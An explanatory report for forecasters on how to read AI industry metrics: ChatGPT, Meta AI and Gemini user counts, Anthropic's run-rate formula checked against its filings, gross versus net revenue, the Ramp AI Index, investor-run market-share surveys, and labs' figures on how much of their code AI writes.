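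| Accounts that opened the chatbot this month (8 million more people tapped the button by accident) | 25.2 million |

Each total is accurate under its own counting rule, but the last is two and a half times the first. Duplicates mostly cause level bias, while accidental taps can cause drift because moving a button can add millions of users to the count overnight.

### ChatGPT's growth and the missed target

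ChatGPT had under 400 million weekly users in January 2025, according to *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that the number passed 400 million in February. OpenAI then reported 500 million for March and 700 million for early August, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). Late that year, OpenAI said the number was more than 800 million. The number reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

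The billion-user milestone is harder to date. On 31 July, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that the company's models reached "more than one billion active users". She gave no time window, and AFP noted that the figure also covered Codex, a programming tool, and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI returned to a weekly figure on 8 September, when Friar claimed in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026) that its products had more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users in August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. By late September the company was citing 1.2 billion.

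| Period | Weekly users added | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February to early August 2025 | 300 million | About 50 million |
| Early August 2025 to late February 2026 | 200 million | About 30 million |
| Late February to August 2026 | 100 million | Under 20 million |
| August to late September 2026 | 200 million | Over 100 million |

The increase in the last row may partly reflect a sudden boom, but "more than a billion" is only a lower limit, so some of the 200 million may have joined earlier. Students also went back to school in September, which may have raised usage. And OpenAI called the new total "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of products other than ChatGPT.

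Outside evidence suggests the growth over the whole period was real. Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, put ChatGPT at about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, when OpenAI's latest weekly figure was more than 900 million. The two figures are consistent, since a monthly count should be somewhat higher than a weekly one.

Executives' passing remarks deserve less trust than formal announcements. In April 2025, Fortune reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks and that a tenth of the world now used the company's systems. A tenth of the world is about 800 million people, and the doubling implies the same number if it started from February's 400 million. Yet in August OpenAI announced only 700 million users. An image generator had gone viral shortly before Altman's remarks, and perhaps many of the people it attracted didn't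 stay.

OpenAI's own forecast was also too high. The Information reported that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, about seven months before it announced the milestone. AFP, citing US media, gave the expected date as early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) called the delay the first real sign of the company "bumping up against its own forecasts".

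The mistake was easy to make. ChatGPT grew from 400 million to 700 million users between February and August 2025. Growth at the same percentage rate would have brought it to a billion in late November 2025, and growth by the same number of users each month would have done so in early February 2026. OpenAI's target date fell between the two, but growth then slowed, as it does on a logistic curve.

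The seven-month delay also makes the error seem larger than it was. ChatGPT probably had between 800 and 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, so the target of one billion was 11% to 25% too high. Closing that gap took more than half a year because growth was slowing. An error of that size may be tolerable in a forecast of computing demand, but it is too large for a bet on when ChatGPT will reach one billion weekly users.

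### Meta AI, Gemini and bundled products

By Meta's own count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in May 2025, 20 months after launch. Epoch AI thinks it probably reached that total because Meta had put the assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Someone who taps the assistant once while looking for a friend's name could count as a user for the month, and nobody outside Meta knows how many of the billion did that.

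Deliberate use looks much lower, at least in the US. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) surveyed US adults online and weighted the results to match registered voters. In the past week, 35% had used ChatGPT, 24% had used Gemini and 13% had used Meta AI. If the ratio of Meta AI users to ChatGPT users were the same worldwide, Meta AI would have had about 300 to 330 million weekly users at the time.

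As Epoch AI itself notes, Meta is strongest outside the US, in countries where nearly everybody uses WhatsApp, so a US poll can't refute a global count. The billion is also a monthly figure, which can be far higher than a weekly one if most people use the assistant only occasionally. The two figures are compatible, but a billion is a poor starting point for estimating how many people rely on Meta AI. Meta could settle much of the question by publishing how many people message the assistant each week.

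Google also reports monthly users. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion, up from 650 million a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, calculated that the app had added only about 50 million, or 5%, in the latest three months. Alphabet's results gave no figures for daily use or paying subscribers. Because OpenAI counts weekly users, comparing ChatGPT's 1.2 billion with Gemini's billion understates ChatGPT's lead.

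Google's announced count of 900 million monthly Gemini users for May 2026 is also 36% above an outside estimate, Sensor Tower's 662 million. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, so it may count kinds of use that Sensor Tower misses, or brief contact that a stricter definition would leave out. Sensor Tower's figure is an estimate too, so the gap alone doesn't show which is closer to the true number.

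Companies sometimes don't define a user at all. SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok, reported 117 million monthly Grok users as of March 2026 in its stock-market filing. According to The News in Data, SpaceX doesn't explain in the filing how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X.

### Paid seats and active use

Companies that sell AI to employers often announce how many seats they have sold. A seat is a licence for one person. A seat counts once the employer has paid for it, even if the employee never opens the product. Bundling can also raise the count. Microsoft's E7 licence combines its AI assistant Copilot with security software and other products, so a company that buys it mainly for the security software also gets Copilot seats.

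Microsoft's results in October 2026 included various Copilot figures but no new total of users. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported these, among others:

| Measure | Figure | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E7 seats | "Millions" | Paid seats |
| Customers with more than 50,000 Copilot seats | Up more than eightfold in a year | Paid seats |
| Daily Copilot users | Up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year | Active use |

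The growth in daily users is the most informative of these for a forecaster. Growth of 50% a quarter compounds to about fivefold in a year (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so growth in the latest quarter was close to the year's average and showed no clear sign of slowing. But without a starting level, forecasters can't tell whether Copilot went from one million daily users to five million or from ten million to fifty million.

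*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to give some idea of how many organisations pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large employers, without using it. The data include paid workspaces even in weeks when nobody used them. In a sample of US public companies, 509 of 521 company-years had at least some messages, so companies rarely paid and sent nothing. This doesn't show how many individual seats went unused, because a company with 10,000 seats and only one employee using the product would still count as active. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.

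Seat counts can also make AI use look too small. Among firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the models' output, measured in tokens, rose roughly fourfold by March 2026. A count of customers would have missed that growth. Seat counts also leave out employees who use their own accounts. In Epoch AI's poll, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only about 18% said their job provided a chatbot.

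The numbers of paying and active users differ widely for consumer products too. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI said in early December 2026 that it had more than 100 million paying users out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, which is about one in 12. In February, the company had announced over 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, over 9 million paying business users. If the 100 million includes both groups, the comparable February figure is 59 million, and paying users grew by about 70% in nine months. If it includes only consumers, the number of paying consumers doubled.

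### Round numbers, new measures and missing updates

Selective disclosure is easy to see in ChatGPT's announced user counts, almost all of which are multiples of 100 million. The public figure stays the same between announcements, even as the actual number of users changes. For example, *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still giving its February figure of "more than 900 million" on 17 April 2026. The repeated figure doesn't mean that growth had stopped.

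A company can also change the measure it reports. Telecomlive's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that nearly a billion people used the two products every week. The July announcement dropped the word "weekly" and referred to all of OpenAI's models. Counting more products may have changed the total very little, since many Codex users probably also use ChatGPT, but it let OpenAI announce a billion users before ChatGPT alone had reached that number. A forecaster should treat the three statements as separate series unless OpenAI publishes data on how they overlap.

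A missing user count is harder to interpret. Twitter stopped publishing its monthly users after they had peaked at about 336 million in early 2018. But Anthropic has never published a total for its assistant Claude, and the traffic firm Similarweb estimates that monthly users of Claude's mobile app rose from 9 million to 157 million in the year to August 2026. Rijo's table of Alphabet's quarterly figures has no Gemini total for the first quarter of 2026, but in May Google announced 900 million users, up from just over 750 million at the end of 2025. Google may have held the number back to announce it at a bigger event.

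A company's silence about its user count is stronger evidence that growth has stopped if the company used to publish updates regularly. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a product has stopped growing, and expects the company to skip an update 90% of the time if growth has stopped and 40% of the time if it hasn't. After one skipped update, the chance that growth has stopped is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 49%. For Anthropic, which never publishes user counts, both percentages would be close to 100%, so the silence would hardly change the forecast.

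A missing update can also put an upper bound on estimates of growth if the company usually announces round numbers promptly. ChatGPT reached 900 million users in late February 2026, and by mid-July OpenAI still hadn't announced a billion. ChatGPT had therefore probably added fewer than 100 million users in four and a half months, or under about 22 million a month. A forecaster could have inferred the slowdown from the public record before anybody reported the missed target. In April, the lack of an announcement would have been almost no evidence of a slowdown, because even at the earlier pace of 30 million a month, ChatGPT wouldn't have reached a billion until June.

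The same method applies to the latest figures. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product chief, again gave a total of 1.2 billion users on 2 November. Its headline adds that 200 million users had joined in two months. But OpenAI had already given the same total in late September, and in early December it said "more than 1.2 billion". If OpenAI would have announced 1.3 billion promptly, ChatGPT gained fewer than 100 million users between late September and early December. That is slower than in August and September, but compatible with the 30 million a month of late 2025.

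Meta's silence is more informative. By October 2026, it had not updated Meta AI's user total for 17 months. Between its launch and the last update, the assistant had added an average of 50 million monthly users each month. At that pace, it would have had nearly 1.9 billion by October 2026, which Meta would surely have had a reason to announce. Slower growth is the most likely explanation, although Meta may have stopped treating the figure as important.

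### Checking a global count against a poll

Forecasters can test a company's total by working out what share of people it implies in a country with good surveys and comparing that share with the survey results. Worldwide totals are hard to test directly because few surveys cover the whole world. For example, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported, using OpenAI's own records, that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

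The US allows a better check of company counts against polls. In August 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, 85% of them outside the US, according to TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's finance chief. That leaves 105 million in the US, or about 33% of the roughly 320 million Americans who use the internet. In Epoch AI's poll about three months later, 35% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past week.

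The match is less exact than it looks, because the 320 million includes children and the poll covers only adults. About 250 million American adults are online. If all 105 million users were adults, the implied share would be 42%, and if a tenth of them were under 18, it would be 38%. The poll's later date probably matters less, because Epoch AI also reports three waves of polling in which the share of Americans using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5% in early summer to 38.9% in November.

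On these assumptions, OpenAI's count implies that 33% to 42% of Americans online used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 35% in the poll. If duplicates and bots had doubled the count, the poll result should have been closer to 20%, so an error that large is unlikely. The comparison could not detect an overcount of 10% or 20%, because the uncertainty about children alone is larger than that.

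## Sales reported by AI companies and payments recorded from their customers

Sales are a better guide than user counts to how heavily customers use AI, because those who give a model more work usually pay more. Accounting standards also govern the revenue in a company's official accounts, but AI companies mostly announce run-rates, which no standard covers.

### How a run-rate works

Run-rate revenue is recent sales multiplied up to a yearly figure. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and it gives its formula in the filings for that sale:

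run-rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) takes the formula from an amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November. Reuters Breakingviews had correctly reported the formula in May, citing an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) reposted.

Multiplying sales from a 28-day period by 13 covers 364 days, almost exactly a year. The more common method, multiplying the latest calendar month's sales by 12, gives a run-rate 11% higher for a 31-day month than for a 28-day February, even if daily sales are the same. A 28-day period also contains four of each weekday, so lower business use of AI at weekends doesn't skew the result.

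Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Ehsan calculated that the company's run-rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. If the split was the same then, Anthropic was earning about $4.3 billion in usage fees every 28 days and $1.2 billion in subscriptions every month.

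Every extra dollar of usage in those 28 days adds $13 to the run-rate, even if the customer never repeats the spending. In May 2026 an AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use. Willison (2026) calculated that this accidental spending would add $6 billion to the run-rate. Anthropic had just announced a run-rate of $47 billion, so the spending could have accounted for 13% of it.

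OpenAI has not published its formula for annualising sales, and in December 2026 it declined to explain it to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic annualise their sales in roughly similar ways, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. But a company can annualise its sales from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Suppose a company's sales grow steadily at a rate of tenfold a year, and annualising its latest day of sales gives a run-rate of $100 billion. Annualising its latest month would give $91 billion, and its latest quarter $76 billion. The choice of period makes no difference when sales are flat, and matters most for the fastest-growing companies.

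### Why the past year's revenue is lower

When a company is growing, its run-rate is higher than its revenue over the past year, because sales were lower for most of that year. Suppose that sales grow steadily by a factor of g a year and that the closing run-rate is R. Then s years earlier, sales were running at R × g^(−s) a year. Adding up that rate over the whole year, from s = 0 to s = 1, gives

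revenue over the past year = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Past-year revenue is 72% of the closing run-rate if sales double in a year, 50% if they grow fivefold and 39% if they grow tenfold. A company growing tenfold with a run-rate of $10 billion has therefore taken in only $3.9 billion over the past year. If it kept growing at that pace, it would take in $39 billion over the next one.

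Anthropic's early figures provide two tests of the formula. The run-rates below come from InterCapital, an investment firm. The 2025 revenue comes from Sacra. The 2024 revenue follows from a Reuters report, relayed by Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025.

| Year | Run-rate at start and end | g | Revenue by the formula | Actual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
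| 2024 | $87 million to $1 billion | 11.5 | $0.37 billion | About $0.38 billion |
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9 | $3.6 billion | $4.6 billion |

The formula works well for 2024 but gives a figure 21% too low for 2025, mainly because growth in 2025 was not steady. Steady growth would have taken the run-rate to only $3 billion by the middle of the year, but it had already reached $4 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Using $4 billion as the mid-year figure raises the estimate to $4.2 billion. A run-rate is also slightly out of date when a company is growing fast, because the middle of its 28-day window is two weeks in the past. Allowing for this lag as well raises the estimate to about $4.5 billion, very close to the actual figure.

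The $9 billion run-rate was therefore a fair description of sales at the end of 2025, even though it was nearly twice the year's revenue. But it was a very poor forecast of 2026, when Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Confusing run-rate with revenue can lead to large errors when a forecasting question asks about revenue in a calendar year. Anthropic's run-rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. If sales stay at that level for the rest of the year, revenue will be about $20 billion in the fourth quarter and about $53 billion for all of 2026. If sales keep growing by 14% a month, as they did in October, revenue for the year will be about $57 billion. To reach $60 billion, Anthropic would need an average run-rate of $107 billion in the fourth quarter.

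### Anthropic's run-rates against its accounts

Some commentators doubted Anthropic's announcements in the spring of 2026. According to Willison, the writer Ed Zitron was very sceptical of the $30 billion run-rate announced in April. Willison thought such doubts unreasonable. He argued that Anthropic had included its figures in fundraising announcements, that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud, and that the true numbers would come out when the company filed to go public. This is a good argument against invented numbers, but a company can also mislead people with a flattering formula, and only the accounts could rule that out.

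In late May, Anthropic announced that its run-rate had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion annualized. In August, Bloomberg reported a run-rate above $65 billion for the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, according to Nolan's (2026) report on the amended filing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

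These comparisons are a little loose, because a quarter and a 28-day window cover different days and sales were growing fast. A stricter test is to place each run-rate in the middle of its 28-day window, assume steady growth between those points and add up the sales for each quarter, as in the table. The announced or calculated run-rates were $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, $30 billion on 6 April, $47 billion in May (here taken as the 15th), $65 billion at the end of July, $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October.

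| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue implied by the run-rates | Revenue in the filings | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $4.8 billion | $4.7 billion | 1% |
| Second | $12.2 billion | $11.6 billion | 6% |
| Third | $17.1 billion | $17.0 billion | 1% |

The difference in the second quarter depends partly on when the run-rate is assumed to have passed $47 billion, and it falls to 2% if that date was 25 May. Either way, Anthropic's run-rates matched its current sales to within a few percent, and the sceptics were wrong about them.

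Leaked figures were also close to the filed results. In mid-October, Anthropic told investors that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and the filing gave $16.96 billion. The company's earlier projections were too low. It had expected $10.9 billion for the second quarter and a run-rate of more than $50 billion by the end of July (Fortune, 2026), but the results were $11.6 billion and $65 billion. A company about to sell shares has good reason to set targets it can beat, though Anthropic may simply have underestimated demand.

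Executives' remarks again need more care. InterCapital quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as telling CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter. Revenue in that quarter was only 2.3 times the previous quarter's. Amodei was probably giving an annualised growth rate, since sales that triple every quarter grow 81-fold in a year (3⁴ = 81). A forecaster who took the remark literally would overestimate the quarter's growth by a factor of more than 30.

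Anthropic's filings are much stronger evidence than a blog post or a leak, because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors in them. But the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for their accuracy, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has to state on its cover. The third-quarter figures are also unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

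### Current sales and future sales

An accurate run-rate can still be of little use for predicting next year's revenue. Anthropic cautions that the measure is not a forecast and that nobody outside the company has verified it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ehsan adds that it can swing with holidays, and that Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly sharply. The run-rate can also include sales to customers who Anthropic later finds broke its rules. Sacra estimates that such customers brought in 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the company loses that revenue if it bans them.

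Investors often call a run-rate "ARR", for annual recurring revenue. The term suits subscriptions that customers have already agreed to renew, but Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can leave at any time. Sacra reports that, at the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn. That was about ten weeks of sales at the run-rate of the time.

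OpenAI's run-rate in the autumn of 2026 shows how quickly growth can stop. Its co-founder Greg Brockman put the run-rate at $40 billion in an internal message in August. It was roughly $50 billion at the end of both September and November. The November figure was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. Forlini took these autumn figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources.

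OpenAI's sales plan was wrong by a fifth, even though the company had far better data on its own sales than any outside forecaster. Its target for weekly users at the end of 2025 was too high by a similar margin. Anthropic's projections for 2026 were too low, so forecasters can't correct companies' internal plans by always lowering them. They can treat a leaked plan as one informed forecast among several and regard an error of 20% or more in either direction as quite normal.

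Selective disclosure affects revenue figures too. In response to the report, OpenAI said that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter (July to September) and that advertising was "scaling rapidly". Both statements may be true, but neither contradicts the report. The doubling came before the two flat months, and OpenAI gave no starting figure for either business.

Anthropic's good record also does not prove that OpenAI's run-rates are accurate. OpenAI hopes to go public in 2027, and its accounts would then allow the same test. OpenAI's flat $50 billion run-rate is in one respect easier to interpret than Anthropic's figures were in the spring, because the period used to calculate a run-rate makes almost no difference when sales are flat.

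### Gross and net revenue

Two companies can also record the same kind of sale differently. Suppose a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented share). Under gross accounting, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue. Anthropic keeps $80 either way, but its reported revenue is 25% higher under gross accounting.

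Whether a company reports gross or net revenue depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or only an agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that this depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal and reports gross revenue. Bedrock's terms support this, according to Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*. The terms name Anthropic as the seller, although Amazon sends the bill and takes both an infrastructure fee and a share of the revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. McKenna thinks that neither method is necessarily wrong, and that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

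A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would lower its revenue by about 6–10%, or $4 billion to $6.5 billion on a run-rate of $65 billion. That is at most about a quarter of the $25 billion gap between Anthropic and OpenAI at the time. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the order of the two companies.

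Gross accounting doesn't distort growth rates as long as partners' share of sales stays the same, because it only changes the level of reported revenue. It does distort them when the mix of sales channels changes. OpenAI recently began selling through Amazon under the same kind of arrangement as Anthropic, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. If OpenAI books those sales in full, then in the example above a customer who moves from Microsoft to Amazon would raise OpenAI's reported revenue from $80 to $100 without spending more.

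Adding the two companies' revenue together also counts Amazon's $20 twice, because Anthropic's $100 already includes it. The same problem can arise with AI market totals.

### Revenue growth without new customers

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times as high as a year before, but the number of people and firms using Claude may have grown at a different rate, because a small share of customers accounts for most of the revenue. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September. They accounted for 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

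Most of the growth seems to have come from existing customers. Sacra gives Anthropic's "net revenue retention" as about 900%. On the usual definition, customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left. If total revenue grew 12-fold, these older customers would account for about three-quarters of current sales.

The number of large customers has the same problem as a measure of adoption. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year. Some of these customers were new, but others were already buying Claude and had only now passed $100,000 in spending. A count based on a fixed dollar threshold will grow fast whenever existing customers spend several times as much as before.

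Price cuts have the opposite effect. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue grew by 47%, but would have grown by 52% if the same usage had been billed at the old prices. Some of that usage may have occurred only because prices fell. As long as prices keep falling, revenue growth will understate growth in the amount of work people give to AI models, which is what matters for forecasts of computing demand.

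### The Ramp AI Index

Payment records show the same transactions from the buyer's side. Ramp, a US financial technology company, provides businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see which of them pay AI companies. Its AI Index is the share of its business customers that paid any amount for an AI product or service in a given period. The index covers more than 70,000 US businesses, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026).

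The main advantage of payment records is that they don't rely on people to remember or admit what they bought. A manager who answers a survey may not know what staff in other departments have bought, but the payments are still recorded. Costa, a consultant, cites a company where employees were spending $120,000 a year on AI with their cards, and none of that spending appeared on any AI provider's dashboard.

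The index misses several kinds of use, however:

- Free use leaves no payment, so a firm whose whole staff uses the free version of ChatGPT counts as a non-adopter.
- Employees who pay for AI themselves don't show up in their employer's records.
- A business that uses Claude through Bedrock pays Amazon, and the bill may look like any other cloud bill.
- AI features inside an ordinary office package are part of the price of the package.

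All of these push the index down. But Ramp's customers chose a young financial technology company, so they may well be more eager to adopt new software than other firms, which would push the index up. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. The index also records only whether a business pays, so a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that spends $10 million.

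Changes in Ramp's customer base are a more likely cause of drift. Suppose 50,000 businesses use Ramp and 40% of them pay for AI. Then 20,000 more join, mostly start-ups, and 60% of these new customers pay for AI. The index rises from 40% to almost 46%, even though no business has started or stopped paying for AI. Ramp could show the size of this effect by publishing a second series that covers only businesses that were customers for the whole period.

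Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check on the index in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*. They collected the paragraphs that mention AI in the annual reports of the large US companies in the S&P 500 and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company's adoption in each year from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business). They then averaged the scores by sector and compared them with Ramp's adoption rates for the same sectors. The correlation was 0.72 in 2023, 0.82 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025, where 1 would mean that the two rose together in a perfect straight line.

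The agreement is stronger evidence because the two sources mostly cover different firms. Ramp's customers are mainly smaller companies, with few from the S&P 500. Companies also write their annual reports independently of Ramp, under laws against materially misleading statements. The scores correlated at 0.76 with industry adoption rates in the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident that Ramp ranks sectors in roughly the right order.

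But a correlation can't show that the adoption rates themselves are right. If every one of Ramp's rates were twice the true figure, the correlation would still be 0.87. The rate also depends on what counts as adoption. In Yu and colleagues' scores for 2025, 21% of S&P 500 companies scored 4 or 5, meaning that they used AI at least at production level, while 82% scored 2 or more, which includes companies that were only exploring it.

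The comparison also provides little evidence about growth over time, because each correlation compares sectors within a single year. Ramp's figures could rise too fast in every sector at once without lowering the correlation. A few extreme sectors may also account for much of the correlation. In software and services, 70% of S&P 500 companies got the top score, compared with none in banking and insurance. Almost any measure of AI use would put software firms ahead of utilities, so a correlation that excluded the technology sectors would be a harder test.

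### Market shares from investors' surveys

Two of the most cited surveys of which AI models companies buy come from venture capital firms that own shares in the sellers. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI. Costa compares their results:

| | Menlo Ventures | Andreessen Horowitz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor in | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Respondents | About 500 US business decision-makers, November 2025 | 100 executives at the world's 2,000 largest public companies, January 2026 |
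| Measure | Share of companies' spending on language models | Share of companies using the models in production |
| Anthropic | 40% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 78% |

In each firm's survey, the company that firm has invested in comes out ahead. Costa points out that the surveys measure different things, but argues that the remaining differences favor each firm's financial interest.

The two sets of figures could both be right. Shares of spending add up to 100%, but a company can be a customer of several AI companies at once, and 81% of the companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey used or were testing three or more families of models. If both surveys are right and describe the same companies, Anthropic has 1.5 times OpenAI's sales but 0.56 times as many customers, so its average customer spends 2.6 times as much. That is quite plausible, because programming tools use models heavily and Menlo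 Ventures put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on AI for coding at 54%.

Other evidence supports the usage figures. In what Costa describes as an independent panel of about 1,000 companies, nearly 85% used OpenAI's models and nearly 55% used Anthropic's. Both shares are somewhat higher than in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, but the order is the same. The Andreessen Horowitz survey had only 100 respondents, so its margin of error would be eight to ten percentage points even if it had chosen them at random.

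The direction of the difference is also weak evidence of bias. The two surveys could have differed in only two directions, so a difference that suits both investors would occur half the time by chance. If the investors' interests did play a role, they may have influenced the choice of question more than the answers. A survey of spending suits the company with fewer but heavier users, while a survey of use suits the company that almost everybody has tried. Each investor could therefore publish accurate results that make the company it backs appear to be ahead.

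Forecasters can use sales to check Menlo Ventures' survey, which put Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, and InterCapital estimates that about 85% of its revenue comes from businesses, which makes $3.9 billion. If that was 40% of the market, companies spent just under $10 billion in total, including about $2.6 billion with OpenAI. Menlo Ventures may define the market differently, for example by leaving out start-ups that buy Claude to build their own products. But if OpenAI's accounts show that it sold far more than $2.6 billion of AI to businesses in 2025, the survey probably overstated Anthropic's share.

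## What AI laboratories report about their own use of AI

AI companies also use their own products heavily. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research and programming is done by AI, and forecasters use these figures to estimate how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. If progress is already twice as fast as in 2024, a forecast that extends the 2024 pace will greatly underestimate it.

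The table shows four of the main figures. Anthropic gave the first in a securities filing and the second in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), one of two posts with that title.

| Figure | Share of what | Who grades | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 | Code contributed | Nobody; the company traces who wrote it | Amount of output |
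| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Research and development work | Claude | How much of a task AI does |
| OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March | Tasks that researchers gave to agents | An AI classifier, on the method OpenAI described in September | Successful tasks |
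| OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day | Not a share | Nobody | Spending at list prices |

None of the four measures how much time the staff saved.

### Claude's share of the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains how the company calculated an earlier version of the first figure. In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production, meaning the code it runs. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Executives had publicly said 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and because ordinary software generated some of the remaining lines. The September figure of over 90% shows real growth since May only if "contributions"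 also means lines merged into production.

Engineers who have AI write 90% of their code may be much less than ten times as fast, because writing code is only part of their job. Suppose an engineer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 24 deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' work and waiting for results. If AI does 90% of the coding, those 16 hours shrink to 1.6 and the same week's work takes 25.6 hours, which makes the engineer about 1.6 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes four hours, the speed-up falls to 1.35. Even if writing code took no time, the other 24 hours would limit the speed-up to 1.67.

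This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 10. Anthropic says it has already reached this kind of limit, because human review of code has become a bottleneck.

AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts, AI writes 90% of the code but saves the engineer no time. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this argument and guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

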